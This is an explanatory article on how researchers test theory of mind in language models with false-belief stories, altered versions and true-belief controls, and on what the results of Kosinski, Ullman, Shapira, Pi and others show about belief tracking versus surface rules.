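# How language models give the right social answer without tracking the mental state behind it, and how to test for it

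## What false-belief tests ask, and what representing a belief would mean

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict behaviour. The term comes from a 1978 paper by Premack and Woodruff on chimpanzees. Developmental psychologists soon took it up, and the false-belief task became their standard test. In this task, people hear a story in which a character's belief no longer matches the facts, then answer a question about what the character thinks or will do. More recently, researchers have given the same kind of story to large language models, and many models answer well. They may do so either by working out what the character believes or by having learned which answer usually goes with stories with that structure.

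### The two classic tasks

The first task is unexpected transfer. Ines puts her bus pass in the desk drawer and goes out to the garden. While she is outside, her father moves the pass to the shelf. When Ines comes back in, where will she look for the pass? The answer is the drawer, because she did not see her father move it.

Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about beliefs*, gave children aged three to nine two sketches of this kind. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both, but 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds did. Forgetting explains little of the failure, since the four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the first location in only about 20% of cases.

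The best-known version has two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne hides it in her own box, and Sally returns. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, used it to compare 20 autistic children, 14 children with Down's syndrome and 27 other preschool children. They asked each child where Sally will look and, as control questions, where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning. Every child got both control questions right. On the belief question, about 85% of the preschoolers and of the children with Down's syndrome passed both trials, while 80% of the autistic children failed both. On the second trial the marble went to a third place, the experimenter's pocket. The children who failed pointed to the pocket, which means they were giving the marble's real location and had no fixed preference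 for the box.

These controls help explain why a child fails the test, but they are less useful for explaining why a child passes. Sally will look where the marble was in the beginning, so the belief question and the memory question have the same right answer, and a child who simply named the starting place would pass. That may be an odd thing for a child to do, but it is much less odd for a system that learns from large amounts of text, in which such stories tend to end the same way.

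In the second task, unexpected contents, the false belief comes from a misleading label rather than from an object being moved. Suppose a tin in an office kitchen is labelled "tea" but is full of screws. Omar, who has never come across the tin before, sees it closed on the counter and reads the label, so he thinks it contains tea. The version for children usually uses a Smarties box that turns out to hold a pencil, and three-year-olds tend to say that a newcomer will expect the pencil. Researchers generally trace the task to Perner, Leekam and Wimmer, who checked in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (1987) whether children failed because they had forgotten the facts, did not know what such a box normally holds, or misunderstood the question. The younger three-year-olds still had difficulty even when the experimenters tried to remove these obstacles.

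### How language models are trained and tested

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* that the first and largest stage of training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of them, until these predictions fit a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Developers then train the model on examples of instructions with suitable responses, and on human raters' judgements of which outputs they prefer. Reasoning models get additional training to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

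A benchmark is a standard set of questions, each with one recorded correct answer, and the score is the share that the model gets right. With a false-belief story, the researcher either asks the question outright or supplies an unfinished sentence, such as "She believes that the bag is full of", and compares the probabilities the model gives to possible continuations. Neither method shows how the model arrived at its output. Another problem is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data. Psychologists have been publishing Sally and Anne stories for four decades. Keller and Eisenmann note that critics raised this objection to the high scores of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on tasks collected from earlier studies.

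### A right answer and the way to it

The normative answer to a social question is the one that human scorers count as correct or proper. For Ines it is the drawer, which hardly anyone would dispute. The answers to other tests are easier to dispute. CRAE, an autism research centre in London, points out that traditional theory-of-mind tasks take their correct answers from general opinion. For example, many people will say that a crying actor is portraying sadness, although the actor probably does not feel sad. The normative answer specifies what a respondent should say, but not how the respondent reaches it.

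Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement about models to researchers asking different questions. Some ask whether a model's answers match people's, while others ask whether the model reaches them by the same kind of computation. Matching answers don't establish matching computation. A lookup table of stored products, for example, gives the right answer for every pair of numbers in it without doing any multiplication. Hu and colleagues also imagine an engineer building a robot to pass the mirror test, in which an animal or child shows self-recognition by touching a red dot on its own forehead. The engineer programs the robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot passes without understanding its reflection, though the test may still be a sensible one for children.

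Ullman (2023) argues in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* that average scores can be misleading. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it would be wrong to report more than 99% success at multiplication, because the one failure suggests that the machine never learned the general procedure. Ullman used this argument to justify giving great weight to a few altered stories that the model GPT-3.5 got wrong. The argument is sound up to a point, but people who can multiply also make mistakes on 213 × 261, so a single failure is informative only to the extent that other causes can be ruled out.

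### Belief trackers and surface rules

What separates the two routes is how the answer behaves when the story changes. Write *s* for a story, *b*(*s*) for what the character believes about the matter in question, and *A*(*s*) for the answer. A belief tracker is any system for which

*A*(*s*) = *g*(*b*(*s*)),

where *g* is some fixed way of turning a belief into an answer. The story affects the answer only through the character's belief. If a change to the text leaves the belief as it was, the answer must therefore stay put, however much else has changed. If the change alters the belief, the answer must change too, provided that different beliefs call for different answers, as they do when the question is where someone will look.

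A belief-preserving edit changes the story without changing where Ines thinks her bus pass is. The pass could become a library card, or her father could put it on the windowsill instead of the shelf, and she would still go to the drawer. A belief-changing edit could add one sentence in which her father calls through the window that the pass is now on the shelf, and Ines believes him. She would then go to the shelf.

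A model that follows a surface rule picks its answer from wording, format or position in the story, without working out what the character believes. Take the rule "answer with the first place mentioned". On the original story it gives the drawer, which is right only because the first place mentioned happens to match Ines's belief. It still gives the drawer after her father has called through the window, which is wrong. If the story opens by saying that the room has a shelf and a desk, the answer changes to the shelf, although nothing about Ines has changed.

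Whether a test can detect this depends on which stories it includes. Suppose it has 100 false-belief stories, all built like the one about Ines. The first-place rule and a belief tracker would both score 100%, and adding a thousand more such stories would not tell them apart. Now suppose each story also has a true-belief control, a closely matched version in which the character knows the facts. In Ines's control, she watches her father move the pass to the shelf, then goes out to the garden and comes back.

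| How the answer comes about | Ines is outside during the move | Ines watches the move | Score on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| From her belief | drawer (right) | shelf (right) | 100% |
| First place mentioned | drawer (right) | drawer (wrong) | 50% |

The rule still gets its 100 false-belief stories right, but it gets all 100 controls wrong. Its average is therefore 50%, about what coin flips would score, so the average alone can't distinguish the rule from guessing. Strict scoring can, because it gives credit only for answering every version of an item correctly. Coin flips would earn credit for about a quarter of the pairs, and the rule would earn none.

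### The same doubt about children

Developmental psychologists first used true-belief controls to check that young children who failed the false-belief task could follow the story. But from about age four, when children begin to pass false-belief tasks, many start to fail the true-belief version and do not pass it again until around eight to ten.

In *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*, Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues (2021) argue that these children don't yet have a concept of belief and use a simpler rule. They assume that a person who sees something knows about it and will act correctly, and that a person who doesn't see it doesn't know and will act wrongly. In a story with only two places, acting wrongly can only mean searching the empty one, which is the answer the test counts as correct. A summary of the work in Medical Xpress (2021)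 gives an example with three boxes, where a child has to understand what the character mistakenly believes in order to choose between the two empty ones.

Perceptual access reasoning is more than a surface rule, since the child has to work out who saw what, but it does not require representing a belief. It would give the right answers in a two-version test whose control has Ines watch the move and stay in the room. It gives the wrong answer when she watches, goes out and returns, because the reasoning starts afresh on her return, when she cannot see the pass. A control excludes only rules that give a wrong answer on it, so the test needs this version to exclude perceptual access reasoning.

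Some researchers dispute this explanation. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, suspected that the true-belief question merely confuses children because they wonder why an adult would ask something so obvious. In their study of 165 four- to seven-year-olds, children who had passed a false-belief task got only 20% of the plain true-belief trials right. The researchers then added a second character who had missed the move, to give the question a point. Children now answered correctly for both characters at a rate well above the 25% expected from guessing, even when the character with the true belief had left and come back.

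Fabricius replied in 2026 that the older children accounted for this result, since the seven-and-a-half-year-olds scored 90% and the four-and-a-half-year-olds 55%. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, answer that his count included children who had failed the false-belief task, and that among those who had passed it, every age group reached at least 75%. Their argument seems stronger because the puzzle concerns children who pass, though they concede that the analysis was formally exploratory. They also observe that answering from reality gets only the true-belief half of such pairs right and perceptual access reasoning only the false-belief half, as in the table above.

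### Two criteria for a valid test

In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (2020), Quesque and Rossetti reviewed psychology's classic tests and concluded that most do not require anyone to represent another person's mental state. They set two criteria for a test that does.

The first requirement, which they call non-merging, is that the character's mental state must differ from the respondent's own. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023), which tests models on conversations that characters leave and rejoin, illustrates this with a television remote control. If you and I both think the remote is on the sofa, I may report your belief correctly just by reporting my own. A language model receives the whole text, including the parts that a character missed, and Kim and colleagues treat that difference in information as the required difference in mental state.

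The second criterion, mentalizing, requires that no simpler process can explain success. A test of recognising joy from laughter fails this criterion, because telling a laughing face from other faces is enough to pass. For models, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) names associative learning and keyword matching as the processes to rule out. Kim and colleagues wrote wrong answers that share many words with the conversation, so that a model matching words would tend to choose them.

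Neither version of the test meets both criteria on its own. The false-belief story satisfies non-merging, but a system can solve it with the first-place rule. That rule fails on the true-belief control, but there Ines believes what the reader knows, so a system could answer correctly by ignoring her and reporting the facts. Ruling out both shortcuts therefore requires correct answers to both versions.

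### What "represent" means here

A model represents a character's belief, in a functional sense, if something in its processing varies with what the character believes, separately from the story's facts and wording, and the model's answers depend on it. This definition leaves open whether the model is conscious. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) take a similar view in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They treat having a skill as equivalent to acting as if one had it, but still count a model's failures on Ullman's altered stories as evidence that it lacks the skill, because the lack shows in its responses.

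This requires more than matching people's answers on a fixed list of stories, but it doesn't require the method people use. That method is itself in dispute. Hu and colleagues list rival accounts in which people apply a theory of how minds work, simulate the other person's decision, or go more directly from visible cues to mental states. A model could represent Ines's belief in the functional sense using a method no person uses.

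Behaviour can support such a claim but not quite prove it, since a large enough lookup table would pass any finite set of altered stories. Ullman had a related practical worry that once someone publishes a systematic generator of altered stories, developers can train later models on its output, and those models may then pass without our learning anything more about what they have learned.

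## False-belief stories that models pass, and altered versions that they fail

In February 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that a language model passed false-belief tasks about as well as a nine-year-old. Later that month, Tomer Ullman of Harvard made small changes to two of the stories, and the same model got 15 of 16 questions about them wrong. Most later experiments with altered stories, including Kosinski's own, build on this exchange.

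### Kosinski's forty stories

The classic stories were probably in the models' training data. For *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) therefore had research assistants who did not know his hypothesis write 20 new unexpected-contents stories and 20 new unexpected-transfer stories.

In one false-belief story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, cannot see what is inside, and reads the label. The model then had to complete three sentences, each in a fresh session. One described Sam opening the bag and seeing what it was full of, which tested whether the model could identify the real contents. Another directly described what she believes is in the bag. The last tested her belief indirectly, by saying that Sam is delighted to have found the bag and that "she loves eating" whatever food the model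 filled in. GPT-3.5, OpenAI's model of November 2022, assigned a probability of 100% to popcorn as the real contents, 99% to chocolate as Sam's belief, and 82% to chocolate in the indirect sentence.

In a transfer story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work, and then John comes home. GPT-3.5 gave a 100% probability to the box as the cat's real location, and 98% to the basket as both where John thinks the cat is and where he will look.

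Kosinski also ran every story with popcorn and chocolate, or box and basket, swapped. A task counted as solved only if the model got all six answers right. GPT-3.5 solved 85% of the contents tasks and all of the transfer tasks, or 93% on average. The version from January 2022 solved 70%, and the first model of that size solved about 30%. Kosinski added GPT-4 when it came out in March 2023 and reported that it solved 95%.

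To exclude simple explanations, he shuffled the words of each of the two stories 10,000 times. GPT-3.5 then gave the right pattern of three answers only 3% of the time for the popcorn story and 11% for the cat story, while random guessing would give 12.5%. Word counts alone therefore cannot explain its success. But shuffling destroys word order and sentence structure, so this check can't exclude rules that depend on them. The reversed stories can't exclude such rules either. They catch a model that favours the word "chocolate", but a model that always repeats the label, or always names the place where the character left the object, gets both versions right. All forty tasks were false-belief tasks, so a model following these two rules would have scored 100%.

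Kosinski went further in one check, adding sentences to the cat story in which Mark moves the cat while John is still there. The model's probability that John would look in the basket fell to 10%. This is the right response to a true-belief control, but he tried it on only one story.

"Repeat the label" is a language pattern that would work on these tasks, and it is not especially obscure. Kosinski thought it would be "quite extraordinary" if the model were using such patterns, because neither he nor the psychologists who designed the tasks had noticed any.

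### Ullman's eight alterations

Ullman tested the same model on altered versions of the popcorn and cat stories and, like Kosinski, compared the probabilities of different completions. His alterations were meant to remove the false belief or to ask about someone who never had it. The last column of the table gives the probability of the original answer, which is now wrong. The first figure is for the sentence about what the character believes, and the second is for the sentence about what Sam loves eating or where the character will look.

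| Alteration | What the character should believe | Probability of the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | It holds popcorn | 95% / 36% |
| Sam cannot read | Nothing definite | 98% / 78% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes it | It holds popcorn | 97% / 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | It holds popcorn | 87% / 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | The cat is in its new place | 94% / 90% |
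| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | The cat is in its new place | 97% / 74% |
| Mark phones John to tell him that he will move the cat, and John believes him | The cat is in its new place | 97% / 94% |
| The questions are about Mark, who moved the cat | The cat is in its new place | 99% / 54% |

Sam can see the popcorn through the transparent bag, so the label should no longer mislead her. This story produced the only right answer of the sixteen, with the model putting 58% on popcorn as what Sam loves eating. Ullman had at first reported a failure there too, but he later found that his original prompt had a double space before the words "Sam finds the bag". With the extra space, the model favored chocolate, at 53%. An extra space between sentences doesn't change what Sam believes, yet it changed the answer. A single result near 50% is therefore weak evidence, whether the answer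 is right or wrong.

When Sam cannot read, the label gives her no reason to think the bag holds chocolate. She can't see inside, so she has no reason to think it holds popcorn either. Ullman requires only that the model not attribute to her the belief that it holds chocolate. A test that offered only "chocolate" and "popcorn" as options would have no right answer.

In the story with the friend, Sam gets true information before she reads the label. Ullman grants that reading the label could conceivably change her mind. That explanation is much less plausible in the story where she wrote the label herself, because she put the popcorn in the bag and nothing has deceived her since. In other variants he tried, ending the story with the character reading the label pulled the model's answer strongly towards the label, as one would expect from a surface rule that relies on the last cue in the text.

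If the containers are transparent or the cat is sitting on top of one, John can see the cat as soon as he looks. Ullman's story with the cat on top includes a sentence in which John looks around the room. The story with transparent containers has no such sentence, but Ullman reports that the errors persisted when he added that John looks carefully. GPT-3.5 also made the error when the containers were opaque but the cat's tail stuck out of the box.

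John learns about the move in advance from the phone call. But the altered story keeps Kosinski's closing line, which says that John does not know what happened in the room while he was away. That line fits poorly with John believing Mark, and some readers might give it more weight than the call.

The questions about Mark seem the most informative. He moved the cat himself, so answering them doesn't require working out what he saw or heard, but GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that he thought the cat was still in the basket. Ullman had suggested beforehand that a model trained on many Sally and Anne stories may have learned that people in them look where the object isn't, and would then give the same answer for everyone in the story.

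### How much a single failure counts

Ullman expected some readers to dismiss the few failures he found as outliers among the many successes Kosinski reported. He answered with the multiplication example, in which one failure outweighs a hundred successes.

Simple probability shows when that answer works. Suppose a model either tracks beliefs, with an error rate of *e*, or follows the rule of repeating the label. If *e* is small, both kinds of model will get nearly all the ordinary stories right, so success on those stories hardly favours either explanation. On an altered story, the rule always gives the wrong answer, while a belief tracker gives it with probability *e*, so one failure multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 1/*e*. If *e* is 5%, that is a factor of 20. But the altered story may also require something besides tracking beliefs, such as knowing that people can see through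 transparent plastic. If a belief tracker would fail half of such stories for that reason, the factor is only 2.

Kosinski raised two objections in a later version of his paper. One was that Ullman had chosen two of Kosinski's forty tasks, and that failures on a few tasks don't show that a model can solve none, or what proportion it can solve. This is true, but Ullman was asking which of two explanations fits the failures, not estimating a proportion.

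The other objection is stronger. A model may fail the transparent-container stories because it does not understand transparency, just as underprivileged children once failed an intelligence-test question because they did not know what a regatta was. In the calculation above, *e* would then be large for those stories. But this objection does not explain the errors about the self-written label or about Mark.

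Kosinski and Ullman also disagreed about what passing would mean. Kosinski had argued that if models can pass these tests without theory of mind, perhaps people can too, and decades of research would need to be re-examined. Ullman replied that GPT-3.5 doesn't really pass, so the problem doesn't arise yet. He expected later models to pass, but argued that the tests could still be valid for children and not for machines, because people judge minds partly by what they know of the process behind the behaviour. It would be rude to ignore a person who wishes you a nice day, for example, but nobody feels obliged to answer a recording that says the same thing when a sensor detects them. Children also receive orders of magnitude less input than language models do. If Ullman is right, a test score alone can't show whether a model has theory of mind.

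### Kosinski adds true-belief controls

Kosinski rebuilt his test in 2023 on reviewers' advice, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the new version in 2024 as *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Each of the forty false-belief stories now had three true-belief controls. In the popcorn controls, Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label, or the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her what the bag holds and she believes it. In the cat controls, John watches Mark move the cat, or Mark phones him with the new location, or Mark takes the cat out and puts it back in the same basket.

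With the reversed versions, each task has eight stories. For each story, the model completed one sentence about the facts and one about the character's belief, and it solved the task only if all 16 completions were right. Guessing by coin flip would solve a task once in 65,536 attempts on average.

The surface rules also fail. A model that always repeats the label gets the false-belief story and the correct-label control right, but is wrong when Sam has looked inside or heard from her cousin. A model that always names the place where John left the cat is wrong when he has watched the move or had the phone call. Either rule would answer half of the belief questions correctly and solve no tasks. In the control where John watches the move, he also leaves and comes back, so this control rules out perceptual access reasoning, the simpler strategy that Fabricius and colleagues attribute to young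 children.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, including 90% of those on unexpected contents and 60% of those on unexpected transfer. The GPT-3.5 model that Ullman had tested solved 20%. That model had solved 90% in an earlier version of Kosinski's test, but fell to 60% when he revised the stories and to 20% when he added the controls. GPT-4 fell from 95% to 75% over the same changes. On most of the tasks where GPT-3.5 passed the revised false-belief stories, it failed at least one control. Kosinski did not quite say so, but this confirmed Ullman's suspicion about GPT-3.5.

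Kosinski compares GPT-4's score of 75% to the performance of six-year-olds. His figure for children is an average over 178 studies, most of which would have used more lenient scoring, so the comparison probably doesn't overstate how well GPT-4 did relative to children.

The controls are straightforward, however, because the text either states outright how the character learns the truth or includes nothing that could cause a mistake. In the popcorn story, the cousin's call comes after Sam has read the label, so a model that relied on the last cue would answer correctly. In the control where Sam looks inside first, the label comes last. GPT-4 also passed this control, but it answered correctly in 88.5% of repeated runs, compared with 99.6% for the version with the cousin's call. That difference comes from a single story, but it is consistent with Ullman's observation about late labels.

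Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) welcomed the controls in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to the same journal, but asked for tests of further alternative explanations, such as associative learning. They pointed out that researchers who study animals and children have built their case gradually, by ruling out one explanation after another.

### Altering the whole set

Eight alterations of two stories can show that a model fails, but they give little idea of how often. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2024) therefore applied Ullman's alterations to Kosinski's original set. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up subtle hints from its owner.

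Their test, Adv-CSFB, has 110 contents items and 73 transfer items. It includes Kosinski's false-belief stories and up to four altered versions of each. The contents stories also have true-belief versions in which the label is correct. One researcher wrote the new stories and another checked them. The models saw one solved example from a different test, then chose between listed answers. The scores below are averages over the two questions about belief.

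The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original transfer stories. It scored 83.3% when someone told the character about the move, and 68.8% when the questions were about the person who moved the object. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on the containers instead of in them.

A model that guessed between two places would be right about half the time, so GPT-4's scores of zero suggest that it kept giving the false-belief answer. Some of the errors may have had another cause, because Shapira and colleagues mention that GPT-4 sometimes replied "both" or "none of the above".

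An older model, the GPT-3 version of January 2022, did better on three of the alterations. It got 66.7% with transparent containers, 71.4% with "on" and 93.8% on questions about the person who moved the object. It may have done so without being better than newer models at tracking beliefs. In all four alterations of the transfer stories, the right answer is the object's real location, so a model can get them right by ignoring the character and reporting where the object is. The older model was also worse at the original false-belief stories, which fits this explanation.

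On the contents stories, nearly all the recent models did well when the label was correct, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than their predecessors when the character could not read the label or had written it. For transparent containers, Shapira and colleagues describe the newer models as better in one sentence and worse in another, so that result is best left aside.

The averages for the whole test don't show that GPT-4 failed two kinds of story completely. It answered 75% of all the questions correctly and got every question right for 57% of the stories. The November 2022 model that Ullman had tested scored slightly higher, at 79% and 61%.

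GPT-4 scored zero on some of these stories but solved 75% of Kosinski's tasks, even with their strict scoring. The two tests used different versions of the model and different question formats, which may account for some of the gap, but the main reason is probably that the stories were altered in different ways. Kosinski's controls state what the character saw or heard, whereas a transparent box leaves the reader to work out that John will see the cat. That step may not have much to do with beliefs, and Shapira and colleagues concede that the transparent stories require some knowledge of physics.

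Models also made mistakes on plainer stories, at least in early 2023. In one example from the same study's 2023 preprint, Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B while Natalie is still in the room. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A, saying she had not seen the move, but nothing in the story suggests that she missed it. That explanation fits the familiar version of the story, in which she leaves the room.

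Shapira and colleagues suggest that this habit may come from training. People seldom write down what is obvious, such as that a character knows where things are, so models trained on their writing may favour surprising continuations. Training to be helpful may also contribute if it leads a model to treat every detail as relevant, including a label that the character cannot read.

They also adopt a harsh standard, under which a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. Many adults would fail that standard. Their evidence supports the more modest conclusion that GPT-4 in early 2023 gave the false-belief answer in many stories where the character had no false belief.

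### Reasoning models and a flower on a chest

By 2026 developers had released reasoning models, and Ullman's stories had been public for three years. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories on his principles so that models could not rely on having seen the originals. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with and without reasoning. All five setups passed the ordinary first-order Sally and Anne stories without error.

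A shoe box labeled "nike shoes" but full of toys replaces the popcorn, and a flower that Lin moves while Adu is at school replaces the cat. The researchers gave full credit for a right answer with sound reasoning, and half credit when the reasoning came close or the model changed its answer after a follow-up question. They published scores for seven of the eight alterations, leaving out the questions about the person who moved the object. The totals here are the sums of each model's scores.

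| Model | Five other stories (out of 10) | Transparent and "on" stories (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Claude without reasoning | 7 | 0 |

The results in the first column are much better than GPT-3.5's. The models now mostly give the right answer in the versions with the trusted friend, the phone call and the self-written label. Reasoning seems to help. Without it, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes because the label would "override his memory", even though Jake had put the toys in the box and written the label himself. When asked why, Claude corrected itself and got half credit.

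Some of the lost points are due more to flawed questions than to the models. In one story, Jake, who cannot read, comes to a road sign, and the question is which way he will turn. The story gives no basis for an answer, and GPT-5 scored zero on that question. DeepSeek R1 lost half a point on a true-or-false question about whether Jake is delighted to find the box. It had inferred that he knew about the toys, but then treated the question's statement about his delight as part of the story.

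The answers marked as failures in the second column are debatable. In the "on" story, Adu puts the flower on a chest and leaves. Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back into the room. The expected answer is that he will look for the flower on the suitcase, where he can see it. But unlike Ullman's story, this one doesn't mention that he looks around. Neither does the story with transparent containers, a plastic bag of water and an aquarium. Both end with the line that Adu does not know what happened while he was away. Most people would probably assume that Adu notices a flower in plain view, but a reader could reasonably take the questions to be about the moment he comes through the door, when he still thinks the flower is where he left it.

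Claude's reasoning is some evidence that it never considered whether Adu might see the flower. In its summary for the "on" story, Claude lists the events in order, notes that Adu doesn't know about the move, calls this "a classic false belief task" and concludes that he will look on the chest. It doesn't mention that he might see the flower. If Claude had raised this possibility and rejected it because the story doesn't mention looking, its answer would have been defensible. Instead, Claude seems to have recognized a familiar plot, although such summaries do not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

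De Haan and colleagues reject that interpretation. They argue that these two alterations are trivial only for someone who can picture the scene, and that a model working from text has to infer in several steps what a person would see at once. The scores fit this explanation, since the models did well on the alterations that involve no visual scene. The scores fit the plot-recognition account about as well, because the two stories are also worded most like the standard version. Adding a sentence in which Adu looks around the room would have helped to separate the two explanations, since it supplies the step that the models supposedly failed to picture.

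The sample is also tiny, with one story per alteration and two questions per story. The zeros in the table come from two stories, so they can't show how often these models fail on stories like these.

Other evidence suggests that GPT-5 can handle some complications that earlier models could not. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a transfer story in which several coloured containers also change places. GPT-5 put about 100% on the blue container, where the character had left the object, at every level of reasoning effort. GPT-4o was sometimes entirely right and sometimes chose whichever container was now in the blue one's old position, as if the character would remember the place rather than the container. The correct answer is still the false-belief one, so the story does not test whether GPT-5 can give a different answer when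 the character knows the truth. Developers have since released stronger models, and published results for them on altered stories are hard to find.

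## Whether the altered stories test belief or something else

When a model answers that Sam expects chocolate in a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", it may have learned a pattern instead of tracking what she believes, as Ullman suspected. But at least four other explanations fit the wrong answer. The model may track beliefs but miss an everyday inference, such as that someone who reads the label on a clear bag also sees what is in it. The altered story may be harder for reasons unrelated to belief, such as extra length or some reasoning about physics. Its wording may be ambiguous enough to make chocolate a defensible answer. Or the output may be unstable, so that slightly different wording would have produced the right answer.

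These explanations predict different results when the story is changed a little further. If the model lacks one inference, adding a sentence that states it should correct the answer, while adding a sentence of similar length about something else should not. If the output is unstable, either sentence might correct it. If the model is relying on a memorized pattern, its answer should stay the same after any addition that leaves the familiar plot in place. If the story is ambiguous, people should have trouble answering too.

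### Adding one inference at a time

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues built a method on this logic in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024, revised 2025). They called it SCALPEL (Selective Comparison of Adversarial Linguistic Prompts to Explain Lacunae) and started from 14 of Shapira and colleagues' transparent-container scenarios. In their example, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted to have found it. The model then completes "She loves eating" with either "ice cream" or "jam". The right answer is ice cream, because she can see it.

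Reaching the right answer takes several inferences: a transparent container has visible contents, a person who reads its label is looking at it, and a person who looks at ice cream recognizes it. Pi and colleagues wrote versions that state one of these inferences outright and leave the rest of the story unchanged. They tested the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, running each scenario 20 times per wording, which gave 280 answers per wording from each model. The models sampled each word at random according to its probability, so their answers could differ between runs.

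| What the story says | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" (original) | 22.14% | 20.36% |
| The container is "see-through" | 18.57% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the transparent container | 18.92% | 20.36% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37.14% | 40.36% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 32.86% | 36.07% |
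| She reads the label, looks, and recognizes what is inside | 54.28% | 89.64% |
| She reads the label, looks, and "recognizes what it says" | – | 27.14% |
| She reads the label, looks, and "visualizes" what is inside | – | 55.71% |

Pi and colleagues added the last two wordings as controls after seeing the other results. They could test these two only on GPT-4, because OpenAI had by then retired that version of GPT-3.5.

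Kosinski had objected that a model might fail these stories because it does not understand transparency. Stating that anyone can see inside the container did not improve GPT-4's score, and Pi and colleagues conclude that transparency does not cause the failures. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because transparency could still be one of several problems. If GPT-4 was missing two steps, supplying only one of them would not raise its score. GPT-4 did score high when the story stated that Anna recognizes the contents, but that wording makes the earlier steps unnecessary, so the score doesn't show that GPT-4 could manage them.

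GPT-4's score roughly doubled when the story said that Anna looks at the container, but it was still below chance. Whether she looked before or after reading the label made little difference, which is some evidence that the model doesn't just follow the last cue in the story. The score rose much more when the story mentioned recognition. GPT-3.5 also improved, to 54% (152 of 280 correct), but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

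Instability alone can't explain GPT-4's jump from 20% to 90%, because scrambling its answers would only pull the score towards 50%. Pi and colleagues instead rule out instability because they count gains in 13 of the 14 scenarios. That is weaker evidence, since GPT-4 started so low that scrambling would tend to raise its score in almost every scenario. Instability could, however, account for the 56% with "visualizes".

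### What stating the recognition gives away

The sentence that worked best also supplies much of the answer. Once the story states that Anna recognizes what is inside, the model only has to connect "what is inside" with the ice cream mentioned at the start, rather than work out what she knows. A surface rule such as "answer with whatever the last phrase about the character refers to" would do that without tracking her belief.

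The control about the label fits this rule rather well. It adds only that she "recognizes what it says" to the plain looking version, yet GPT-4 scored 27% on it and 40% on the plain version. The extra words refer back to the label, and the answers moved towards it.

The rule explains the result for "visualizes" less well. Both verbs come before "what is inside", so the rule predicts ice cream for both, but the scores are 34 points apart. GPT-4 apparently responded to the difference in meaning, since a person can recognize only what is really there. But "visualizes" is an awkward control because people usually visualize things they cannot see. A reader might suppose that Anna has read "jam" and is picturing jam, which would make the right answer unclear.

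A cleaner control would put the ice cream in an opaque tub. Anna reads the label, and then her brother lifts the lid and recognizes what is inside without showing or telling her. The right answer is now jam, but a model that follows the last phrase about the contents would say ice cream.

Pi and colleagues conclude that the models do more than match patterns but have a less robust theory of mind than people. They point out that their added sentences made the stories no more similar to Kosinski's originals, so resemblance to familiar test items can't explain the gains. This is a good argument against the idea that the models memorized whole stories, but it doesn't rule out short rules about wording, which can apply to stories the models have never seen.

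Keller and Eisenmann read the study more generously, as evidence that many of the errors come from models' limited knowledge of the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. They argue that a model that has only read about transparent bags has trouble inferring that a person sees what is in one. But adding the fact that anyone can see inside the bag made no difference, while adding information about Anna helped. Pi and colleagues consider the step from looking to recognizing arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. If they are right, a model that needs to be given that step lacks part of the ability being tested.

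### Auxiliary task demands

Psychologists use the term "auxiliary task demand" for a feature of a task that creates difficulty unrelated to the ability the task is meant to measure. For example, a child may understand beliefs but lose track of the story or misunderstand the question. Turning the sums in an arithmetic test into word problems adds an auxiliary demand because the test now also requires reading, whereas using larger numbers only makes the arithmetic harder.

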